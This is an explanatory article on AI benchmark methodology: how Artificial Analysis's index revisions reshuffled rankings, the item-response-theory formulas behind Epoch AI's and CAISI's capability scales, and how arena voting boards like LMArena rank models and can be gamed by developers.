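| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 6 | 43 | 12 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 6 | 42 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 8 | 44 | 11 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro went from two points behind Kimi K2.6 to one point ahead of it. Of the ten possible pairs of models, seven kept their order, two reversed and one had been a tie. The distances changed much more than the order. The best of these open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April, and the best was 11 points behind in June, although no developer had released anything better or worse. A reader comparing the two published gaps might have concluded that open-weight models were falling behind quickly.

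Artificial Analysis changed the weights and the tests at the same time, so readers can't tell from the totals how much of this came from each. Gemini lost ground to GPT-5.5 along with the open-weight models, so the revision's effect wasn't limited to Chinese or open-weight models.

In September the index changed twice within a few days of the release of GPT-6 Astra. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, shows Astra's main rival, Claude Fable 5.1, leading it by 66 to 61 under version 4.1.1. Four days later, under version 4.2, the lead was 57 to 55, and three days after that, under version 4.3, both models scored 53. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 under version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), two points more than Astra, but 51 under version 4.3, two points less.

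Astra outscored Fable 5.1 on some of the new tests. On GDP.pdf, which version 4.2 added with a weight of 10%, Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, a gap worth 0.7 points on the index. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra also led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, added in version 4.3, by 59.1% to 52.0%, which was worth another 0.7 points. Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, the larger addition in version 4.2.

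When an index is revised just after a release, it is hard to rule out that the new model's result influenced the revision. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had planned the changes for months, had delayed them to keep the index stable through earlier launches, and now needed to keep up with the frontier. It also added AA-Briefcase, which helped Astra's rival, and this is evidence against the idea that it chose tests to favour OpenAI. Artificial Analysis could avoid the question by announcing the dates and contents of revisions before it knows which models they will affect.

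The falling scores also show why a fixed score is a poor definition of "frontier". In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50, among them Moonshot, Z.AI and Meta. Under version 4.3 in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50. A threshold of 50 would have removed four companies from the frontier just because the index had changed.

### The largest revision

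Version 5.0 gave 40% of the weight to three tests new to the index: FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. Another 25% went to revised editions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience, and the remaining 35% to tests carried over unchanged from the previous version. None of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 is still in the index in its original form.

The gap between open-weight and closed models grew again. The strongest open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3, according to IT之家, and 12 points behind under version 5.0. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights and planned to do so by 4 November. Among models already available to download, the highest score was 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5. This would put Kimi K3, which scored 57 in July, at 32 or lower.

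So in late October a writer could have defended saying that open-weight models trailed by 3, 12 or 26 points. The difference between 3 and 12 comes from using different versions of the index, and the difference between 12 and 26 comes from using different lists of eligible models.

IT之家 attributes the wider gap to the greater use of private tests. Tests with private tasks or hidden answers now carry 60% of the weight, up from 45% in version 4.3 and 20% in version 4.1. This change may explain part of the gap, but the two tests on which the site found the gap most striking are both public. K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. HLE-Diamond alone accounts for about a quarter of K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit, so a real weakness in expert knowledge and scientific work probably explains a good part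 of the deficit.

### Is a single number worth having?

Lambert, who writes about open models, has several objections to treating the gap as a single number. One is that benchmark scores don't always match practical usefulness. He argues that Gemini 3 had excellent scores but hardly mattered in the tools where people were using AI agents. Another is that developers can train models to score well on the index. If a company builds or buys a training environment that resembles one of the tests, its models will improve on that test, perhaps more than on similar work elsewhere.

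Lambert suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind. But he rejects the idea that this explains their results, and calls their models genuinely strong. The index can't show how large the effect is. Measuring it would require comparing models on work that no developer had prepared for.

datamager objects to the index as a measure of progress, because its top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later while the models improved. Artificial Analysis could avoid such drops only by keeping saturated tests, and the index would then be of little use for ranking the leaders.

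Artificial Analysis accepts that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". That claim is hard to judge without knowing what the comparison is for. The legal index is more useful to a buyer who needs a model for legal research. Neither index helps much in choosing a model for work in Swahili, because the main index is mostly English text. Cost can also matter more than a few points. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 under version 4.3, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

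A better defence of the index is that Artificial Analysis tests all the models itself by the same rules, so a developer can't choose only the results that make its model look good. It also publishes the weights and component scores, so a reader who disagrees with the weights can apply others. This makes the total a reasonable first guide to which models are worth comparing in detail at a given date.

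With version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a separate measure for comparisons over time, the Progress Index, which covers major models since November 2022. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability from item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers use when students have answered different questions.

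## How can models be compared when they took different tests?

A weighted index needs every model to have taken the same tests. Over several years that rarely happens, because testers replace saturated benchmarks and seldom run the new ones on old models. Averaging whatever scores exist can then put models in the wrong order. A model that scored 80% on easy tests would rank above one that scored 50% on hard tests, even if the second would have scored higher on both. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that missing results did more damage to simple averages when the tests differed more in difficulty.

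Educational testers avoid this problem with item response theory, whose mathematics goes back to work by Lord and Novick in 1968. They treat each student's ability and each question's difficulty as unknown numbers and estimate them all together from the right and wrong answers. A question is rated as hard if able students tend to miss it, and a student is rated as able for doing well on questions that others found hard. Although these ratings depend on each other, a computer can find the ones that best fit the results if enough students have questions in common.

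### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) on the same method. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

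Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Models with ability far below the benchmark's difficulty all score near 0% and models far above it all score near 100%, so the benchmark can't separate the models within either group.

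The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Those ten points of ability add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but is useful over a narrower range. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

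### Linking two models through a third

Suppose that model X has taken only an easy test and model Y only a hard one. A third model, Z, has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | not taken |
| Y | not taken | 40% |
| Z | 80% | 30% |

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that both tests have a slope of 0.1. Turning the formula round gives the distance between a model's ability and a test's difficulty:

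C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Z's 80% puts it 13.9 points above the easy test, and its 30% puts it 8.5 points below the hard one, so the hard test must be about 22 points harder. X's 70% puts it 8.5 points above the easy test. Y's 40% puts it about 4 points below the hard test, and therefore about 18 points above the easy one. So Y is about 10 points more able than X, despite its lower score. By the same formula, X would probably have scored 20% on the hard test and Y 86% on the easy one.

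The result depends heavily on Z. If a better harness had raised Z's score on the hard test from 30% to 40%, the hard test would look easier and Y's lead over X would shrink to about 5 points, even though neither model's results had changed. This is a risk because many of the outside scores that Epoch AI collects come from testers who used different harnesses.

The more benchmark scores link the models, the less the comparison depends on any one score. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs without a score. To avoid basing a model's overall rating on too few results, Epoch AI now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

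Because Epoch AI fits all the benchmark results together, new results can also change the overall score of a model whose own results haven't changed. In an earlier Epoch AI table, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points and GPT-5.4 had 156.1. By September 2026, GPT-5.4 led with 156.5 points to Gemini's 154.6. Both gaps are small, so neither order was very secure.

### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150

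Like an Elo scale, the ECI has an arbitrary zero point. Its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the expected scores unchanged.

In their paper, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, numbers chosen for convenience, according to its FAQ. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

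### What the uncertainty ranges mean

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score. The table compares the earlier figures with the newest full set, which Epoch AI took from its index on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Earlier score and interval | September score and interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 150.0 (none) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) |
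| Kimi K3 | – | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 (155.4–165.8) | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |

In the earlier figures, GPT-5.5 is probably ahead of Kimi K2.6, even though their intervals overlap between 155.4 and 159.3. Kimi K2.6 would be the better model only if its true score were near the top of its range and GPT-5.5's were near the bottom. If the two errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, GPT-5.5 would have a more than 90% chance of being ahead.

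The errors were probably not independent, which strengthens the case for GPT-5.5. Even GPT-5 had an interval, although Epoch AI had defined its score as 150. All three intervals extend about three points below the score and nearly eight above it. This suggests that much of their width came from uncertainty about the position of the whole scale. An error there would shift all the scores together without changing their order. In the September figures, the two reference models have no interval, the other intervals are much narrower, and those for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 no longer overlap.

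The September table ranks Kimi K3 ninth. Its interval overlaps with Fable 5's by less than half a point, and the same rough calculation gives Fable 5 about a 98% chance of being ahead. But four of the eight models above K3 (GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8) have scores inside its interval. K3 was very likely behind the leaders, but its rank could have been anywhere from fifth to ninth. The blogger scaling01's unofficial July estimate for K3 was nearly two points lower, but the gap to Fable 5 was similar (4.5 points, compared with 5.2 in the September table).

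Fable 5 ranked first, 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but each model's score had an interval about six points wide, so calling Fable 5 the most capable model on this evidence would have been close to guessing.

In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian method, partly to compare models directly. The new method produces thousands of plausible versions of the whole scale. Counting how often one model beats another across these versions is a better way to rank the two than checking whether their intervals overlap. However, the intervals still rely on the formula being correct, and they don't account for the possibility that a developer trained a model on the test questions.

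### CAISI's simpler version

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used another form of item response theory when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. It fitted the results of single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gave every task the same slope:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points triple the odds that a model solves a task. This is close to the usual Elo scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds by 10 and 200 points multiply them by about 3.2. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, each with a margin of 28. On CAISI's scale, a 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

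With a single slope, a given lead multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. On Epoch AI's scale, a ten-point lead multiplies the odds implied by a benchmark score by about 2.2 on WeirdML but by about 8 on ARC-AGI. *Models*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, explains that this kind of consistency gives the one-slope version a special status in measurement theory. However, the one-slope version gives a badly written task, which strong models fail almost as often as weak ones, as much weight as a good one.

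The method works well even when some results are missing. GPT-5.4 mini has a rating, although CAISI's table has no ARC-AGI-2 result for it. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the cyber test from part of the test.

The results still depend on which benchmarks are chosen and how they are weighted. If all models attempt the same tasks, a one-slope scale ranks them by the number of tasks they solve, after any weighting, as an ordinary index would. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. The next table applies that rule to the nine benchmarks in CAISI's published results, although CAISI fitted the scale in its main chart to 16.

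| Domain | Benchmarks | Weight of each | Claude Opus 4.6, average | DeepSeek V4 Pro, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | 2 | 10% | 69.5% | 59% |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 10% | 81.5% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 20% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 6.7% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| All five domains | 9 | | 70.7% | 63.1% |

The single cyber test counts three times as much as any of the mathematics tests. If each benchmark had equal weight, Opus 4.6's lead would fall from 7.7 points to 4.8. An average of only science and mathematics would put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead by 1.6 points. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them to produce this order. Someone else could still reasonably pick a different list, such as one without a cyber domain.

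Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows that the organization's index also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. For its mathematics and software versions, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in that subject alone. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 in general does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well in other subjects. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to make a cybersecurity version.

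Kimi K3's poor results in exploit development probably had little influence on its general score of 157.3. Its first place in web design also had little influence, because Epoch AI leaves out tests with Elo-style ratings, which don't fit a formula that needs scores between 0 and 1.

### Do models have a single ability?

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. They chose it because it was the simplest option, then checked how well it predicted the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

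Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then further sums that account for what is left. The first component covered about half the variation, and all the benchmarks counted positively towards it, as one would expect of a general ability. Models scored high on the second if they were good at working with software tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

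The second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores to do the analysis. But the component fits what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities, which makes it a little more credible than the statistics alone would.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large first component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. If the abilities are separate, a company trying to catch up could reach the frontier in the subjects it trains for and stay far behind in others. K3 is excellent at office work but weak at research mathematics, which seems to fit the second explanation better, though one model can't settle the question.

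Other researchers have reached different answers about the number of abilities:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75% of the variation.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a main factor of almost 70%, but up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.
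- Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, needed a general factor and another for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.
- *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tried every number from one to twelve and chose four, using mostly older benchmarks.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because an analysis can find a factor only if the benchmarks test for it. For example, ten benchmarks of reasoning and coding can't show whether understanding video is a separate ability.

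A model with four abilities replaces the single term α(C − D) with a weighted sum:

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)

Each a is how much one ability matters for the benchmark, and d is again the difficulty. This formula can describe a model that is strong in coding and weak in vision, but it needs much more data. With the 179 models and 38 benchmarks of the Rosetta Stone paper, the single-ability formula has 255 unknown numbers, and there are about five scores to estimate each one. The four-ability version has 906, with about one and a half scores for each. Different sets of abilities can then fit the scores about equally well, and a researcher has to add assumptions to choose among them. A four-ability scale also doesn't produce a single ranking unless someone decides how much each ability should count, which brings back the problem of weights.

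The range of release dates may also make ability look more general than it is. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but it cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Height and vocabulary are closely related among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, but much less so among children who are all ten. Similarly, a single score may be very good at separating GPT-4 from GPT-5 but much less good at separating two models released in the same month. Arguments about who is at the frontier are nearly always about models released close together.

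### Are all the points the same size?

According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available measure of AI can support such a claim. The size of an ECI point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose, and other curves would fit the benchmark scores about as well. Lewis compares this to IQ, a scale whose designers decided that the step from 85 to 100 should equal the step from 130 to 145.

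The choice of curve changes the estimated gaps in ability between models, but not their order on a single benchmark. With Epoch AI's logistic curve, improving from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes about 1.7 times as much extra ability as improving from 50% to 60%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which is also S-shaped and hard to tell apart from the logistic curve in the middle, the two improvements take almost the same amount.

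CAISI's single slope doesn't fully avoid the objection. If its assumptions hold, a 200-point lead always means triple the odds of solving a task from the set. But Lewis points out that being three times as likely to answer mathematics questions is different from being three times as good at mathematics.

Epoch AI agrees with part of this. It calls individual ECI values meaningless by themselves, and warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Its best evidence that the scale is still useful comes from a measure outside the index, the "time horizon" estimated by the research group METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for individual benchmarks with enough data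 was 62%. So the combined score contains information that most single benchmarks lack, but this comparison covers a wide range of models and is weak evidence about a gap of two or three points between the leaders.

Developers' own results can also introduce error, since a company may publish only the tests on which its model did well. Epoch AI replies that it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which appear even when a model does badly. It has no similar remedy for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

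## What do voting arenas measure, and why do they reorder the leaders?

Visitors to an arena write their own requests and vote for the better answer, so developers have no fixed set of questions to train on. The best-known arena, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its text leaderboard drew on 9.2 million votes by 22 November 2026, and Stanford's annual AI Index uses arena scores to compare American models with Chinese ones. The votes measure which answers people prefer. People often prefer the correct answer, but they also respond to length, tone and appearance, so an arena can rank models very differently from a test with an answer key.

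### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the text board types a request, and Arena shows answers from two models without naming them. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena then reveals the names, and votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking. Since May 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary conversations with a single model into comparisons and counted the votes from them. These conversations bring in longer and harder requests, with more coding.

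Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a positive strength, π, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Under the Bradley-Terry method, a model with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 2 in 60% of comparisons, because 3 is 60% of their combined strength. If strength is proportional to 10^(rating/400), this becomes the usual Elo formula. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena at first used ordinary Elo updates, which adjust two ratings after each vote, so the order of the votes affected the result. The Bradley-Terry method avoids this by using all the votes at once.

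Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats model C in 60 of 100, and A is never compared with C. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to 1 that A would beat C, so the ratings predict that A would win 69% of the time. Arena can therefore rank 427 models even though most pairs have rarely or never been compared.

If A and C do meet 100 times and win 50 each, the best-fitting ratings put A about 23 points above B, and B about 23 above C. These ratings predict that A beats B 53% of the time and C 57%, but A actually beat B 60% of the time and C 50%. Because each model has only one rating, the ratings can't show that C does better against A than against B.

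Some models also appear in far more comparisons than others. Since July 2025, Arena has corrected for this by giving each comparison less weight if the models in it appear often. The correction widens the error margins, so more models tie.

### What a rating lead means

In July, Kimi K3 led Claude Fable 5 by 48 points in web design, which implies a win rate of about 57%. But 0dev's *Arena.ai Shares Leaderboards for Agent Arena and Frontend Code Arena* gave K3 a 76% win rate over competitors such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 would need a 200-point lead to win 76% of its comparisons with Fable 5 alone, so the figure is probably its average against the whole field. The next table shows how such an average arises, using Fable 5's July rating and three weaker models' ratings from Arena's June leaderboard.

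| Opponent | Opponent's rating | K3's expected win rate at 1,679 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,631 | 57% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 1,530 | 70% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1,432 | 81% |
| Laguna XS.2 | 1,299 | 90% |
| Average of the four | | 74% |

A model's average win rate rises whenever the site adds weak opponents, even if its position among the leaders stays the same. The difference between two models' ratings is a better guide to how they would do against each other.

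### What voters can see

On the coding arena, a visitor asks for an application, such as a text editor with a dark mode, and each model plans the work, creates and edits the files, and delivers a web application. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* explains that voters can try each application in a live preview and open its source code. They are supposed to judge whether it works, how easy it is to use, how closely it matches the request, and how well it is designed.

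A voter will notice an ugly layout or a dead button within seconds. Finding a security flaw, or code that will be hard to change later, takes careful reading of the source, which voters don't have to do. A high rating is therefore good evidence that a model builds attractive, working pages, but weak evidence that a company could safely maintain the code. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* quotes the standing instructions for the site's earlier web-development test, which also made design part of the task by telling every model to act as an expert front-end engineer and a great designer.

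Copilot Arena is closer to everyday programming. Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities* describes it as an extension for a popular code editor that offers developers two suggestions from unnamed models while they work. Developers need the code for a real program, so their choice should depend less on how the code looks and more on whether it fits the program.

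The text board also includes programming, with requests about software accounting for 3.1 million of its 9.2 million votes, according to Arena. But voters there usually judge an explanation or a piece of code in a chat, without a finished application to try.

### Why a less accurate model can win

In January, the Artificial Analysis index ranked GPT-5.2 first, Claude Opus 4.5 second and Gemini 3 Pro third. Arena's text board of 22 November reverses that order, with Gemini 3 Pro in 24th place, Claude Opus 4.5 in 47th and GPT-5.2 in 108th (the last two at their "high" settings). GPT-5.2 is seven places below a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, a much weaker model on tests of mathematics and science.

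Old votes may account for part of this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million Arena comparisons, found that Arena had stopped showing most of its older models to voters, so those models' ratings rest on requests from an earlier period. In a simulation with four models, where requests gradually shifted from one kind of task to another, removing one model halfway through changed the final order.

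Easy requests also shrink the advantage of a more capable model. In November 2025, only 5.5% of requests were demanding enough for Arena's Expert category. Suppose model X answers 90% of these requests correctly and model Y answers 60%, and voters choose the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise choose at random. X would win 65% of the expert comparisons. If both models answered all the other requests correctly, X would win only 50.8% of comparisons overall, a lead of about six rating points. If voters slightly preferred Y's tone and chose it in 52% of the easy comparisons, Y would rank above X.

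A model's score also depends on who uses the arena and what they ask. Singh and colleagues describe Arena's users as leaning towards software developers. A public sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of the study, Arena also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents. The share of non-English requests rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian could have gained points without improving.

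Different voters can rank the same models differently. On Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a rival voting board, Gemini 3 Flash was tied for first in March 2026 and Gemini 3 Pro was third. Arena's text board ranks Gemini 3 Pro 26 places above Flash.

Preference is a reasonable thing to measure for a wedding speech or a shop's home page, where quality depends largely on whether people like the result and a correctness test would have little to grade. A high arena rating is weaker evidence of skill in mathematics or law, because voters often can't tell which answer is right.

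### Correcting for style

Arena tries to separate the content of an answer from its presentation by adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + c(s_A − s_B))

Here r is a model's rating in suitable units, s measures a feature of style, such as answer length, and c is how strongly voters favour that feature. The computer estimates c and all the ratings together from the votes.

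Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons between equally good models. If model P always writes the longer answer and beats model Q 60% of the time, the plain method puts P about 70 points ahead. The corrected method rates them level, because length explains all of P's advantage. The corrected rating estimates how the models would compare if their answers looked alike, while the plain rating compares the answers users actually received.

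The correction can go too far or not far enough. Some long answers win because they explain more, and the correction removes part of the credit for that. But a flattering tone still helps a model unless Arena can measure it. In August 2025, Arena dropped the correction from its web-search board after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two biases in its new votes from ordinary conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Outsiders can check how much such corrections matter, because LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the ranking code and the site releases some of its votes.

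### Can developers game an arena?

Fresh requests protect an arena from the simplest kind of cheating because there is no answer key to leak. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. A developer with many recent Arena conversations can therefore partly prepare for the next month's requests.

Access to those conversations was very unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. At their peaks, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of a day's comparisons, against 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that open models account for 40.9% of the total. The study's figure is similar, at 38.6%, if fully open-source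 models are counted along with open-weight ones.

To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Arena objected that a language model had judged these comparisons, so they don't show how people would have voted. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a gain on Arena-style requests and not on MMLU is what one would expect if developers can train for the arena specifically.

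Several of the researchers had a stake in the leaderboard because they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on it. The study grew out of Cohere's dissatisfaction with how rarely those models appeared. The researchers disclosed this in the paper.

#### Choosing the best of many versions

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the main board in the first three months of 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the board for images. Google had ten on the main board. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score may pick a version that voters really prefer, or one that was lucky with its votes.

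The more the versions differ, the larger the advantage. If their scores have a standard deviation of s, the best of 20 will be about 1.9s above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.2s. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in its main text, but 100 points from ten in a summary. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

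Both estimates can be right. If each version had 3,000 votes, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of about six points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Arena's figure is therefore close to the effect of luck, whereas in the simulation the versions also differ in how much voters like them. New votes after the release gradually remove the gain from luck, but not the gain from a real preference for one version.

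Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena answered that the error margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

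Arena defends choosing the version that voters prefer, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This holds only if that version is also better for other purposes, and Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that it is.

#### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena's text leaderboard in second place. Voters had seen an "experimental" version that Meta had customised to appeal to them, which differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site.

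The experimental and downloadable versions of Maverick ranked far apart. In votes that Arena released in July 2025, the experimental version was ninth, between Grok 3 Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 board, those two neighbours are 158th and 161st, and the downloadable version is 260th. The July ranking didn't correct for style, which may explain some of the gap of about 100 places. Even so, the experimental version's rating seems to have been a poor guide to the model customers could use.

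#### What Arena changed

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that puts a model on the board shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. If a model's votes come from anonymous testing, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

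Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every private version and strictly limiting how many a developer can test, such as to three at a time. The policy still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw an unreleased version. Developers also receive conversations from these tests, so those that test more get more data to train on. Arena has a commercial reason to accommodate developers, because it earns its income by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses.

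Dishonest voters are a separate risk. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes earlier research in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top places. Attackers could recognize a model's answers even though its name was hidden, and vote for that model every time. Arena now discards votes from users with unusual voting patterns and votes from conversations in which the user tries to make a model identify itself, which are less than 4% of the total.

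The same paper found that removing a handful of carefully chosen honest votes could also change the leader, on web-design and image boards as well as in text. This shows how little separates the top models, but it isn't evidence that the published rankings are wrong, because exactly those votes wouldn't be lost by accident.

### Who leads the boards now?

The table lists the leaders on 22 November 2026. The text ratings of the top five come from Arena, and the other ratings come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's boards.

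| Place | Text board | Rating | Web-design board | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,824 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,819 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,772 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,512 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,769 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,766 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1,488 | Kimi K3 | 1,659 |

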